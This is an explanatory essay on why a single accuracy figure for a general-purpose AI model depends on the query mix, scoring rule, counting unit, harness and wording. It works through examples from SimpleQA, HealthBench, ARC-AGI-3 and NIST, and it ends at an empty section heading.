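# Why a single accuracy figure for a general-purpose AI model is ill-defined

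## What does an accuracy figure for a model measure?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that takes in text, and often images or files, and responds to almost any request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Developers publish percentage scores for their models at every release, newspapers repeat them, and buyers and regulators use them to decide whether a model is reliable enough for some purpose. The most common score is accuracy, which is roughly the share of test questions the model got right. It depends on what the testers asked as well as on the model.

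A *query* is one request to a model, including any attached text or files. It could be "What is the capital of Peru?" or a 200-page contract with an instruction to list the clauses that favour the seller. A *query mix* (statisticians call it the query distribution) is the share of each kind of query in a set. For example, a law firm's mix would include many queries about contracts, while a secondary school's would include many about homework. A *category* (a stratum in statistics) is a group of queries whose results a tester reports together, such as those that share a subject, language or type of task.

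Test queries mostly come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of queries with a *scoring rule* for what counts as right, wrong or unanswered. Testers can also draw queries from a *usage log*, a record of what real users sent to a deployed model. The log usually covers only part of the *production traffic*, which is all the queries a deployed product receives.

### Accuracy as a function of two things

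Write M for the model and P for the query mix. Then A(M, P) is the average score of M over queries drawn from P:

A(M, P) = Σ P(q) · s(M, q)

The sum runs over all queries q. P(q) is q's share of the mix, and s(M, q) is M's average score on q over repeated runs, since a model can answer the same query differently each time. If the mix within each category stays fixed, the sum simplifies to each category's accuracy times its share of the mix, added over all categories.

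Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of school arithmetic questions and 60% of questions about municipal bylaws. Its accuracy is 91.5% on a test that is 90% arithmetic and 10% bylaws, and 63.5% if those proportions are reversed. A tester can obtain any figure from 60% to 95% by changing the mix of questions, without changing the model.

"The accuracy of M" is ill-defined because it doesn't specify P, the mix of questions, just as "the boiling point of water" is ill-defined until someone states the pressure. Once P is given, A(M, P) is well defined, and testers can estimate it as precisely as they like. The problem is different from measurement error. Testing M on ten million more questions from the same mix would narrow the error bar around A(M, P), but it wouldn't show how accurate M is on a different mix.

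Every benchmark sets P, usually without comment. If its builders include 300 law questions among 1,000 and count each question equally, they give law a weight of 30%. "M scored 88% on benchmark B" is a sound statement, but omitting "on benchmark B" leaves P unspecified.

### When the job supplies the mix

For narrow systems, leaving P unstated does little harm because the system's job determines it. For a machine that reads handwritten postal codes in a sorting office, P is the mix of envelopes that come down the belt. The mix isn't perfectly constant (December brings more handwriting), but the operator can pull a few thousand envelopes from the belt, check them by hand and measure accuracy on the mix the machine will face. When people in the office quote "the accuracy of the reader", they all mean its accuracy on that mix.

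A general-purpose model has no fixed mix of tasks on which to measure its accuracy. *How Do You Measure AI?*, a Communications of the ACM article from the GPT-4o period, gives the example of a model that can both produce art in the style of the Dutch Masters and write Python code. A user may know that the model is among the best in general without knowing whether it is good at the task they need done. Averaging scores for the two abilities requires weights, and nothing about the model determines what those weights should be.

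*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models under common conditions. It described each use of a model as a scenario, a combination of task, subject domain and language. No evaluation could cover every scenario, so the researchers chose 16 core ones, all in English. Before their work, developers and researchers had tested each model on an average of only 17.9% of those core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Accuracy figures for two such models came from different mixes of scenarios, so comparing them gave little evidence about which model was better.

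Even a narrow system's accuracy depends on the cases it is tested on. Medical researchers have known for decades that the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test changes with the patients who take it, which is called the *spectrum effect*. Suppose a study in a specialist hospital compares people with advanced cancer against healthy volunteers. The test looks excellent because large tumours are easy to detect and healthy volunteers have little that could be mistaken for one. When a family doctor uses the same test on people with early cancer and people with conditions that resemble it, the test misses more of the cancers and raises more false alarms. This is separate from the more familiar problem that a positive result means less when a disease is rare, which happens even if the detection rate stays the same. In the spectrum effect, the detection rate itself changes. So even a test with one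 purpose and a yes-or-no output has an accuracy only relative to a population. For a model that accepts any request, that population is far more varied, and no particular setting defines it.

### What counts as right

The score s(M, q) also depends on the choice of scoring rule. Many rules give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much information this discards by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with a single right answer each. Both models date from 2025 and have long since been superseded, but the arithmetic still holds. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them.

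| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, minus one for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy, with o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini gave false answers to three in four questions, while the other model gave false answers to roughly one in four and declined to answer about half. A user who believes every answer would therefore accept about three times as many false ones from o4-mini.

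OpenAI explains the pattern with the example of a question about someone's birthday. A model that guesses has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while one that abstains is certain to score none, so over thousands of questions the guesser comes out ahead. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would change the ranking here, putting gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead by 20.7 points to 20.25.

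The right penalty for a wrong guess depends on the use. A wrong guess does no harm in a pub quiz but could do serious harm in a question about drug doses. In the sorting office, the job also determines the penalty, since the operator knows what a misrouted letter costs and what it costs to have a clerk read the envelopes that the machine rejects. A general-purpose model has no single job that would determine the penalty.

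The scoring rule and the query mix also interact. The model cannot determine an answer to some queries, because the information isn't available or the question is ambiguous. If a tenth of the queries are like this and the rule gives no credit for declining, accuracy cannot rise above about 90% except by lucky guesses, however careful the model is. OpenAI uses this point to argue against the idea that better accuracy will eventually eliminate hallucinations, its word for confident false answers. It says accuracy will stay below 100% in real use, but a model can still avoid stating falsehoods by declining when unsure.

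A person or program also has to apply the rule. This is easy for computer code, which testers can run to see whether it works. They can check short factual answers against a key. For longer answers, they often use a *grader model*, an AI model that judges whether another model's answer is correct, and its mistakes affect the accuracy figure. If the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 86%.

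### Claims, answers and tasks

A model's accuracy depends on whether we count claims or answers, since the same model can get 2% of its claims wrong and include a falsehood in a third of its answers. An answer to "When was she born?" makes one claim, while a page of biography might make twenty. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then about 33% of twenty-claim answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

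Errors are seldom independent, and the share of answers affected depends on how they cluster. Only 2% of answers are affected if every false claim sits in an answer that is entirely wrong, but 40% are if no answer contains more than one false claim. A *hallucination rate*, the share of claims or answers that state something false, therefore means little unless its denominator is known. The denominator matters even in the SimpleQA comparison, where each answer is a single fact. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26% of all questions, but 54% of the questions it attempted.

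The unit of counting can also change the query mix without anyone noticing. If a tester pools all claims from all answers, the twenty-claim biography counts as much as twenty birthday questions, so long answers dominate the figure. Averaging within each answer first gives the biography the same weight as one birthday question.

Testers usually score agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps, on the whole task. An agent can make several false starts, correct them and still get full marks, or it can get 49 steps right and fail on the fiftieth. Without a record of the steps, neither result can be converted into accuracy per claim.

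### The settings around the model

Finally, M usually includes more than the model. A test also fixes which tools the model can use, such as web search or a code interpreter, and how much reasoning effort it can use before answering. It also fixes the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that determines its tools, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed.

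ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few moves the player needs as well as whether it finishes. In November 2026, *Results*, the official table of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, whereas the adapted one, called Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations.

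The setup can reverse a ranking. On the standard harness, Faisal ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%, well ahead of Astra. In ARC Prize's table, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% and ranks behind GPT-6.2. That table lists one number per model without the setup, but its 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches Faisal's adapted figure and is far from the standard 49.8%, so the top entries are probably all adapted runs.

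Reasoning effort also affects the score, by an amount that depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at every effort level for the predecessor that came out in September 2026. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, and the model did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. With the adapter, scores at every level were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

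OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the proper setup for testing models on ARC-AGI-3. In July OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the increase to keeping the reasoning and condensing old context. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. The two claims are compatible, and by September ARC Prize had come to treat one harness as a measure of how models compare under identical minimal conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels.

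Strictly, then, M in A(M, P) must stand for a model together with its tools, effort level and harness, and s for a stated scoring rule. A careful tester can record all of these and hold them constant, and any change in the figure beyond chance variation then comes from P.

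## How far can the figure move when only the queries change?

With the same model, settings and scoring rule, changing the queries can move the accuracy figure anywhere between the model's accuracy in its worst category of queries and its accuracy in its best. Realistic changes cover only part of that range, and we can calculate how much with simple algebra.

### The weighted average and its bounds

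Sort all queries into categories, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The share of category k, written w_k, is the sum of P(q) over the queries in it. The model's accuracy in that category, a_k, is its average score on those queries, with each query counted in proportion to P(q). Collecting the terms of A(M, P) by category then gives

A = Σ w_k · a_k

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so A cannot rise above the highest a_k or fall below the lowest. It reaches the highest only if every query comes from the model's best category, and the lowest only if every query comes from its worst. Moving queries gradually from the best category to the worst takes A through every value in between.

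Hardly anyone sends a model queries of only one kind, so it helps to have a limit for smaller changes too. Suppose a fraction d of all queries moves between categories while accuracy within each category stays the same. The figure falls most if all of those queries leave the best category and land in the worst, so A changes by at most

d × (highest a_k − lowest a_k)

Moving a tenth of the queries from one category to another can change the figure by up to 5.8 points if category accuracies range from 40% to 98%, but by at most half a point if they range from 85% to 90%. A single figure is therefore fairly reliable for a model that does about equally well in every category, and less reliable the more the model's accuracy varies between categories.

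The limits depend on how finely the tester divides the categories. A model might score 80% on medical queries overall but 50% on drug interactions in children. Splitting a category can widen the range of the a_k but never narrow it, because the category's accuracy is a weighted average of its parts' accuracies. The formula also requires the queries within a category to stay similar from one set to the next. If a new set of legal queries is harder than the old one, a_k for law falls even though the model is the same. A tester who tracks only subjects will mistake this change in the queries for a change in performance.

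### One example in full

This example uses two invented models and three categories of query: everyday help (such as rewriting an email), current facts (such as today's exchange rate), and rare facts (such as the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century composer).

| | Everyday help | Current facts | Rare facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of model A | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy of model B | 95% | 88% | 60% |
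| Share of queries in a chat app | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Share of queries at an archive | 10% | 20% | 70% |

In the chat app, model A comes out ahead:

- A: 0.80 × 98 + 0.18 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 95.4%
- B: 0.80 × 95 + 0.18 × 88 + 0.02 × 60 = 93.0%

At the archive, model B wins easily:

- A: 0.10 × 98 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.70 × 40 = 55.8%
- B: 0.10 × 95 + 0.20 × 88 + 0.70 × 60 = 69.1%

A's figure has dropped by 39.6 points and B's by 23.9, though neither model has changed at all.

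We can also work out where the lead changes hands. Hold current facts at 20% and let r be the share of rare facts, which leaves 0.8 − r for everyday help. A is 3 points better than B at everyday help, 2 points better at current facts and 20 points worse at rare facts, so its lead in points is

3 × (0.8 − r) + 2 × 0.2 − 20 × r = 2.8 − 23r

The lead reaches zero when rare facts make up about 12% of queries (r ≈ 0.12), and both models then score 89.4%. A buyer choosing between them only needs to know whether rare facts make up more or less than about 12% of its own queries.

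The chat app's figure also barely reflects A's weakness on rare facts. If A's accuracy on them rose from 40% to 60%, the chat app's figure would go from 95.4% to 95.8%, while the archive's would go up by 14 percentage points.

### Splitting a gap into a mix part and a performance part

Often two published figures differ in both the model and the queries. If the tester has the category results, they can split the gap. Write w and a for the shares and category accuracies behind the earlier figure, and w′ and a′ for those behind the later one. Then

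A′ − A = Σ (w′_k − w_k) · a_k + Σ w′_k · (a′_k − a_k)

The left sum is the mix part, the change we would see if only the shares had changed. The right sum is the performance part, which comes from changes in accuracy within categories.

Suppose the developer of model A releases a new version that is better in every category, scoring 99% on everyday help, 92% on current facts and 50% on rare facts. Meanwhile, users have started asking harder questions, and the three categories' shares of queries have moved from 80%, 18% and 2% to 60%, 20% and 20%. The accuracy figure falls from 95.4% to 87.8%. The old version would have scored 84.8% on the new queries, so the change in queries lowered the figure by 10.6 points and the better performance raised it by 3.0. Someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

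The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955 to compare rates between populations. Economists use a related method based on regression, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two overlap only in special circumstances. Machine-learning researchers use a version for models whose performance drifts after release. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in average error into a covariate shift, where the inputs change, and an outcome shift, where the right answers to the same inputs change. Outcome shift matters for questions about current facts, because their right answers can change within months.

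When two models have different strengths, the gap between their figures can be split in two correct ways that rank the models differently. Suppose one developer reports A's 95.4% in the chat app and another reports B's 69.1% at the archive, a gap of 26.3 points. On the chat app's queries, B is 2.4 points worse than A, and the change in query mix accounts for the other 23.9 points. On the archive's queries, B is 13.3 points better than A, and the change in mix accounts for a drop of 39.6 points.

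Statisticians often average the two versions, which here makes B 5.5 points better. That average is B's lead on a query mix halfway between the chat app's and the archive's (45% everyday help, 19% current facts and 36% rare facts), which possibly nobody has. A figure for how much better B is therefore needs a stated query mix, just as a figure for B's accuracy does.

### What happens with real models

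Testers get the cleanest measurements by holding everything but the queries constant. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a pool of questions from 54 existing benchmarks, each labelled by subject and skill. The researchers drew test sets of 1,000 questions from the pool in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, and in the subject proportions of two other tests, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times for 15 openly downloadable models. Across the four mixes, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The largest shifts were 5.0 points in English and 7.3 in Korean.

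Those numbers are modest, probably because a broad subject such as science contains both easy and hard questions, so a model's accuracy doesn't differ much between subjects and changing their proportions can't move the overall figure much. Sorting queries by difficulty has a much larger effect.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations. A grader model awards points for each answer against a list of criteria, so the score is closer to a share of available points than to a share of right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores 56.9 on the full set and 34.2 on HealthBench Hard, before any adjustment for answer length. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the Hard subset as 1,000 examples that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time. The model and the grading method are the same, so the 22.7-point gap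 comes from the queries. These scores imply that Astra averages about 62.6 on the other 4,000 conversations.

The unadjusted scores are better for this comparison because the adjusted ones, 58.3 on the full set and 36.6 on the Hard subset, come from slightly different scoring rules. OpenAI deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones, at a rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters on the full set and 3.92 on the Hard subset. The choice hardly matters here, as the gap between the two scores shrinks by only a point.

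OpenAI also reports 95.4 for Astra on HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations. This version changes the scoring as well as the queries, because it grades answers only on criteria that physicians agreed on. The subset makes up 73% of the full set, so if Astra earned 95.4 on it under the ordinary rules and zero on everything else, its full score would be about 70, not 56.9. Much of the gap must therefore come from the scoring.

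Larger gaps appear between separate benchmarks in one field. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks. The mean score was 83% on PubHealthBench, which tests public-health knowledge, and 24% on MedXpertQA, which tests expert clinical reasoning. Some of this difference may come from question format, since some formats are easier to guess on. Still, "accuracy on medical questions" can refer to widely different scores.

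### The GPT-5 error rates

Comparisons are harder to interpret when a developer changes the queries, tools and counting unit together. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is out of date as an account of what models can do, but it has an unusually good set of figures for one model, gpt-5-thinking, under different conditions. All are error rates, so lower is better.

| Queries | What counts as an error | Web browsing on | Web browsing off |
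| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts representative of ChatGPT production traffic | False claims, as a share of claims | 4.5% | – |
| LongFact, broad concepts | False claims, as a share of claims | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, specific objects | False claims, as a share of claims | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore, biographies | False claims, as a share of claims | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | Wrong answers, as a share of questions | – | 40% |

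LongFact uses prompts for detailed answers about concepts or particular things such as people and places, while FActScore uses prompts for biographies of notable people. For both, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer, check them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

This makes the last column a clean comparison for its first three benchmarks. Without browsing, OpenAI measured an error rate of 1.1% on concepts and 3.7% on biographies, and only the queries differed. With browsing, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. Browsing lowered the error rate on biographies by 2.7 points, about as much as switching from biographies to concepts did without it, and removed most of the difference between the two kinds of query. In the formula, a tool that mainly helps in a model's weakest category brings the a_k closer together, so the mix matters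 less.

The rate for production traffic is harder to interpret because OpenAI used a different grading procedure. At 4.5%, it is four to six times the rates on LongFact and FActScore with browsing on, though the model, the unit and the access to the web were the same. The production grader checked for major and minor errors in answers to realistic prompts, and we cannot tell how many errors it would have found in the FActScore biographies. Ordinary conversations are probably harder for the model than these two benchmarks, but how much this raises the error rate is uncertain.

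OpenAI checked the production grader by having people independently judge claims it had extracted. Their judgments of whether a claim was factual matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed, and they took this as a reason to trust it.

People disagreed with the grader on 25% of the claims they checked, while the measured error rate was only 4.5%. The checked sample probably contained many more doubtful claims than the model's usual output. If the grader had flagged only 4.5% of that sample, people would have had to reject at least 20.5% of it, which fits badly with the finding that they tended to miss errors. The 75% agreement rate is then some evidence that the grader performs reasonably on difficult claims, but nobody can use it to calculate a margin of error for the 4.5%. Relative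 results, such as a claim error rate 65% below o3's, are more reliable to the extent that the grader makes the same mistakes with both models.

Counting responses instead of claims gives another figure for the same traffic. OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. This is close to the 4.5% error rate for claims only by coincidence. Responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, so a 4.5% error rate implies about one false claim for every three responses. Since only 4.8% of responses contained a major error, most false claims must have been minor or clustered in a few responses.

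SimpleQA's 40% error rate is the furthest from the rest, but several things changed at once. The model had no web access, and OpenAI counts the error rate over all questions, including those the model declined. The model answered 55% correctly and gave no definite answer to 5%, so it was wrong on about 42% of the questions it attempted. Browsing was off for both SimpleQA and the biographies, so tools can't explain the gap between 40% and the 3.7% for biographies.

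The queries explain much of the gap between the two error rates, but they differ partly in the unit being counted. A model writing a biography can select which facts to include and leave out a date it can't recall. A SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, so the model can only answer or decline. A model can therefore have a 40% error rate on such questions and a 3.7% error rate on the facts it includes in biographies.

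In the Astra card, OpenAI reports factual error rates on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. It warns that these rates should be much higher than production rates and should not be used to estimate them. The warning is right, and it also applies, less strongly, to any test that uses queries chosen for their difficulty.

### What a margin of error covers

Some developers publish their scores with a margin of error. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, and the usual formula gives 86%, plus or minus 3 points. That margin describes only how much the figure might vary if the tester drew another 500 questions of the same kind.

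A different mix of queries can move the figure far outside that margin. On 10,000 queries from the chat app, model A would score 95.4%, plus or minus 0.4 points. Its accuracy at the archive is 39.6 points lower, a difference of nearly a hundred times the margin.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, gives a formal account of what such margins cover. It distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

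Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins. If a model always gets the same 50 questions right on a 100-question benchmark, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, because running the test again will produce the same result. Its generalized accuracy is 50% plus or minus about 10 points, because another 100 questions of the same type could easily have been a little easier or harder. If the model instead has an even chance of getting each question right every time it answers, one run again gives a score near 50% with a margin of about 10 points. Repeated runs will shrink the margin for both quantities, because all of the uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency.

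NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains what goes wrong when testers ignore the difference between generalized and benchmark accuracy. The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a margin that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The distinction can also affect comparisons, because two models may differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

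Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. It treats each result as the product of the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In its standard form, if p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

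The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. Its chance falls to 50% on a question that is harder by 1.4 and rises to 94% on one that is easier by 1.4. The analyst assumes that the easiness values follow a bell curve, estimates its width from the data, and averages p over the whole curve. This average is the generalized accuracy, and it includes questions that nobody has written yet.

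The researchers tried this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. The method requires extra assumptions about the questions, some of which the analyst can check.

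The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. Their failures on that task would therefore be more predictable, a difference the average does not show.

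Yet generalized accuracy extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. If 2% of the benchmark's questions concern rare facts, the wider population is assumed to have about 2% as well. In NIST's results, GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the tested models compared with physics and biology, so a chemist should expect lower accuracy than the overall estimate, and perhaps lower than the bottom of its interval. The chemist needs a separate estimate for chemistry, since widening the interval around the overall estimate wouldn't solve this.

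Developers' own intervals have similar limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an overall score that weights benchmark categories equally, and benchmarks equally within each category. To get a 95% interval for the difference between two models, the developers redrew the test tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculated the scores. They note that this interval leaves out systematic grading errors and variation between training runs. It also leaves out the choice of weights, since every recalculation used the same ones. The developers also used the overall score as a target when improving the model, so the weights influenced which variants they preferred as well as how they described the result.

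### The same question in other words

Two wordings of one question count as two queries, and a model may answer one correctly and fail on the other. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the score depends on that choice of wording.

The researchers took questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite them in different structures and tones. They discarded near-copies, then kept only the versions that other AI models judged to have the same meaning as the original. Human reviewers checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the filtering in 97% to 98% of cases. The final sets had 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, most with seven to ten wordings. Between 18 and 21 models answered all of them. Each column in the table gives the result for that column's median model, so the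 columns don't subtract exactly.

| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one wording | Outcome depends on wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
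| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

These ranges follow the same logic as the bounds on A, with each question as a category and its wordings as the queries. Choosing the worst wording of every MMLU question could lower a typical model's accuracy from about 71% to 46%, and choosing the best could raise it to 87%. Ordinary users do neither, and their good and bad wordings mostly cancel out, so rewording changes the outcome of many individual questions but changes the average only a little. In one group of models, average accuracy on MMLU was 67.2% on the original wordings and 67.7% across all wordings. On GSM8K it was 88.0% and 85.7%.

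Models with the same average accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to users. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on any wording of any question, while a second always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Both average 50%. If five people each ask the same question in their own words, all five will get a right answer 3% of the time from the first model and 50% of the time from the second. At least one will get a right answer 97% of the time from the first model and 50% of the time from the second. Which model is better depends on whether someone can recognise a wrong answer and try again.

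Faghih and colleagues found less extreme pairs of this kind among real models. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings on MMLU, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead in getting all five wordings of a question right and 9.3 points behind in getting at least one right.

Part of this variation could be randomness between repeated runs. To check, the researchers asked four models questions from three benchmarks, putting each question in seven wordings and asking each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, which left little room for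 disagreement. Repeating a benchmark in its original wording therefore measures only part of the inconsistency that users will meet.

Some of the numbers in the table probably overstate the effect of wording alone. When the researchers reran four models on GSM8K with nothing changed, the share of wordings answered correctly shifted on 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. The models tested were also mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the larger ones were steadier. Scaling up within a model family raised the share of GSM8K questions answered correctly in every wording from 68% to 81% on average.

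Testing more wordings could only increase the number of questions whose outcome depends on the wording. An AI model wrote all the rewordings, which were polite, complete and correctly spelled versions of benchmark questions. Faghih and colleagues suggest weighting wordings by how often they occur in practice, which would require knowing what people type.

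## How do benchmark questions differ from what people ask?

Companies and research groups have collected several large records of what people type into chatbots, but benchmark builders rarely start from these records. They look for questions that a tester can grade and that models still get wrong. Such questions are a small and unusual part of what people ask.

### Why builders prefer hard questions

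A benchmark question needs an answer that a tester can check, as "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" does. A request like "Help me write to a friend whose father has died" has no such answer, because many different letters would do. Liu, Xie and Jiang point out in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) that real queries tend to be open-ended and to depend on context, which makes reference answers difficult to obtain for large numbers of them.

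Benchmark questions also have to separate strong models from weak ones. If ten models take a test, a question that five of them answer correctly separates 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 possible pairs. A question that nine answer correctly separates only 9 pairs, and one that all ten answer correctly separates none. In general, a question that k of n models answer correctly separates k(n − k) pairs, which is largest when k is half of n. A builder who wants a clear ranking from few questions will therefore favour those that about half of the models get right. The average score then lands near the middle of the scale, however well the same models do in everyday use.

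Once every model being compared can answer a benchmark question, that question no longer helps to rank them. Benchmark builders then write harder questions, and scores start low again. A model that scores 40% on a new benchmark may well answer nearly all of an ordinary user's questions correctly.

Benchmark builders select for difficulty even when they start from real conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark, Arena-Hard-200, built from prompts that visitors had typed into a public website for comparing chatbots. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. To check the ratings, they looked at which model visitors had preferred on 50 prompts rated above 8 and 50 rated below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the high-rated prompts and 22% of the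 low-rated ones. The researchers then kept the 200 prompts that three models all rated 9 or higher.

This is a sensible way to rank models, and all 200 prompts came from real people. But GPT-4's advantage was much smaller on the prompts the researchers threw away. Someone who mostly types prompts like those would rarely have noticed which model was answering.

### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA, the source of several figures in the previous sections, shows both kinds of selection. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues report that they accepted only questions with a single, indisputable answer, which makes grading easy. They also collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4, using its responses to find questions it struggled with. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the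 time, both scored below 40% on the resulting 4,326 questions.

Choosing questions that one model gets wrong lowers that model's score by construction, but it lowers another model's score only to the extent that the other model gets the same questions wrong. Claude, from a different company, still scored below 40%, so most of the questions are probably about obscure facts, not just facts that GPT-4 missed. This helps explain why gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong without web access. Its users would have seen that error rate only if they had asked similarly obscure questions with browsing switched off.

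*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleQA also had wrong answers in its key, too many questions on some topics, and questions that largely repeated others. A repeated question unintentionally gets double weight in the query mix. The researchers removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, leaving 1,000 questions. Their version is a better test of what a model remembers, but its mix is still the builders' choice, since balancing topics doesn't bring them closer to the proportions in which people ask about them.

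AA-Omniscience is a newer and larger test of the same kind, with 6,000 questions in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) explains that an AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. One question asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". That year would be a rare fact in the invented example of the chat app and the archive.

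The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) are also unlike a normal conversation. Testers tell the model the question's field and subject, ask for only the answer, and tell it to say so when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools. A grader model then marks the answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The scoring rule penalises wrong guesses, as OpenAI recommends. Someone asking about Redding's phrase would probably leave out the instruction about not knowing and let the model search the web.

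### Hard cases from real conversations

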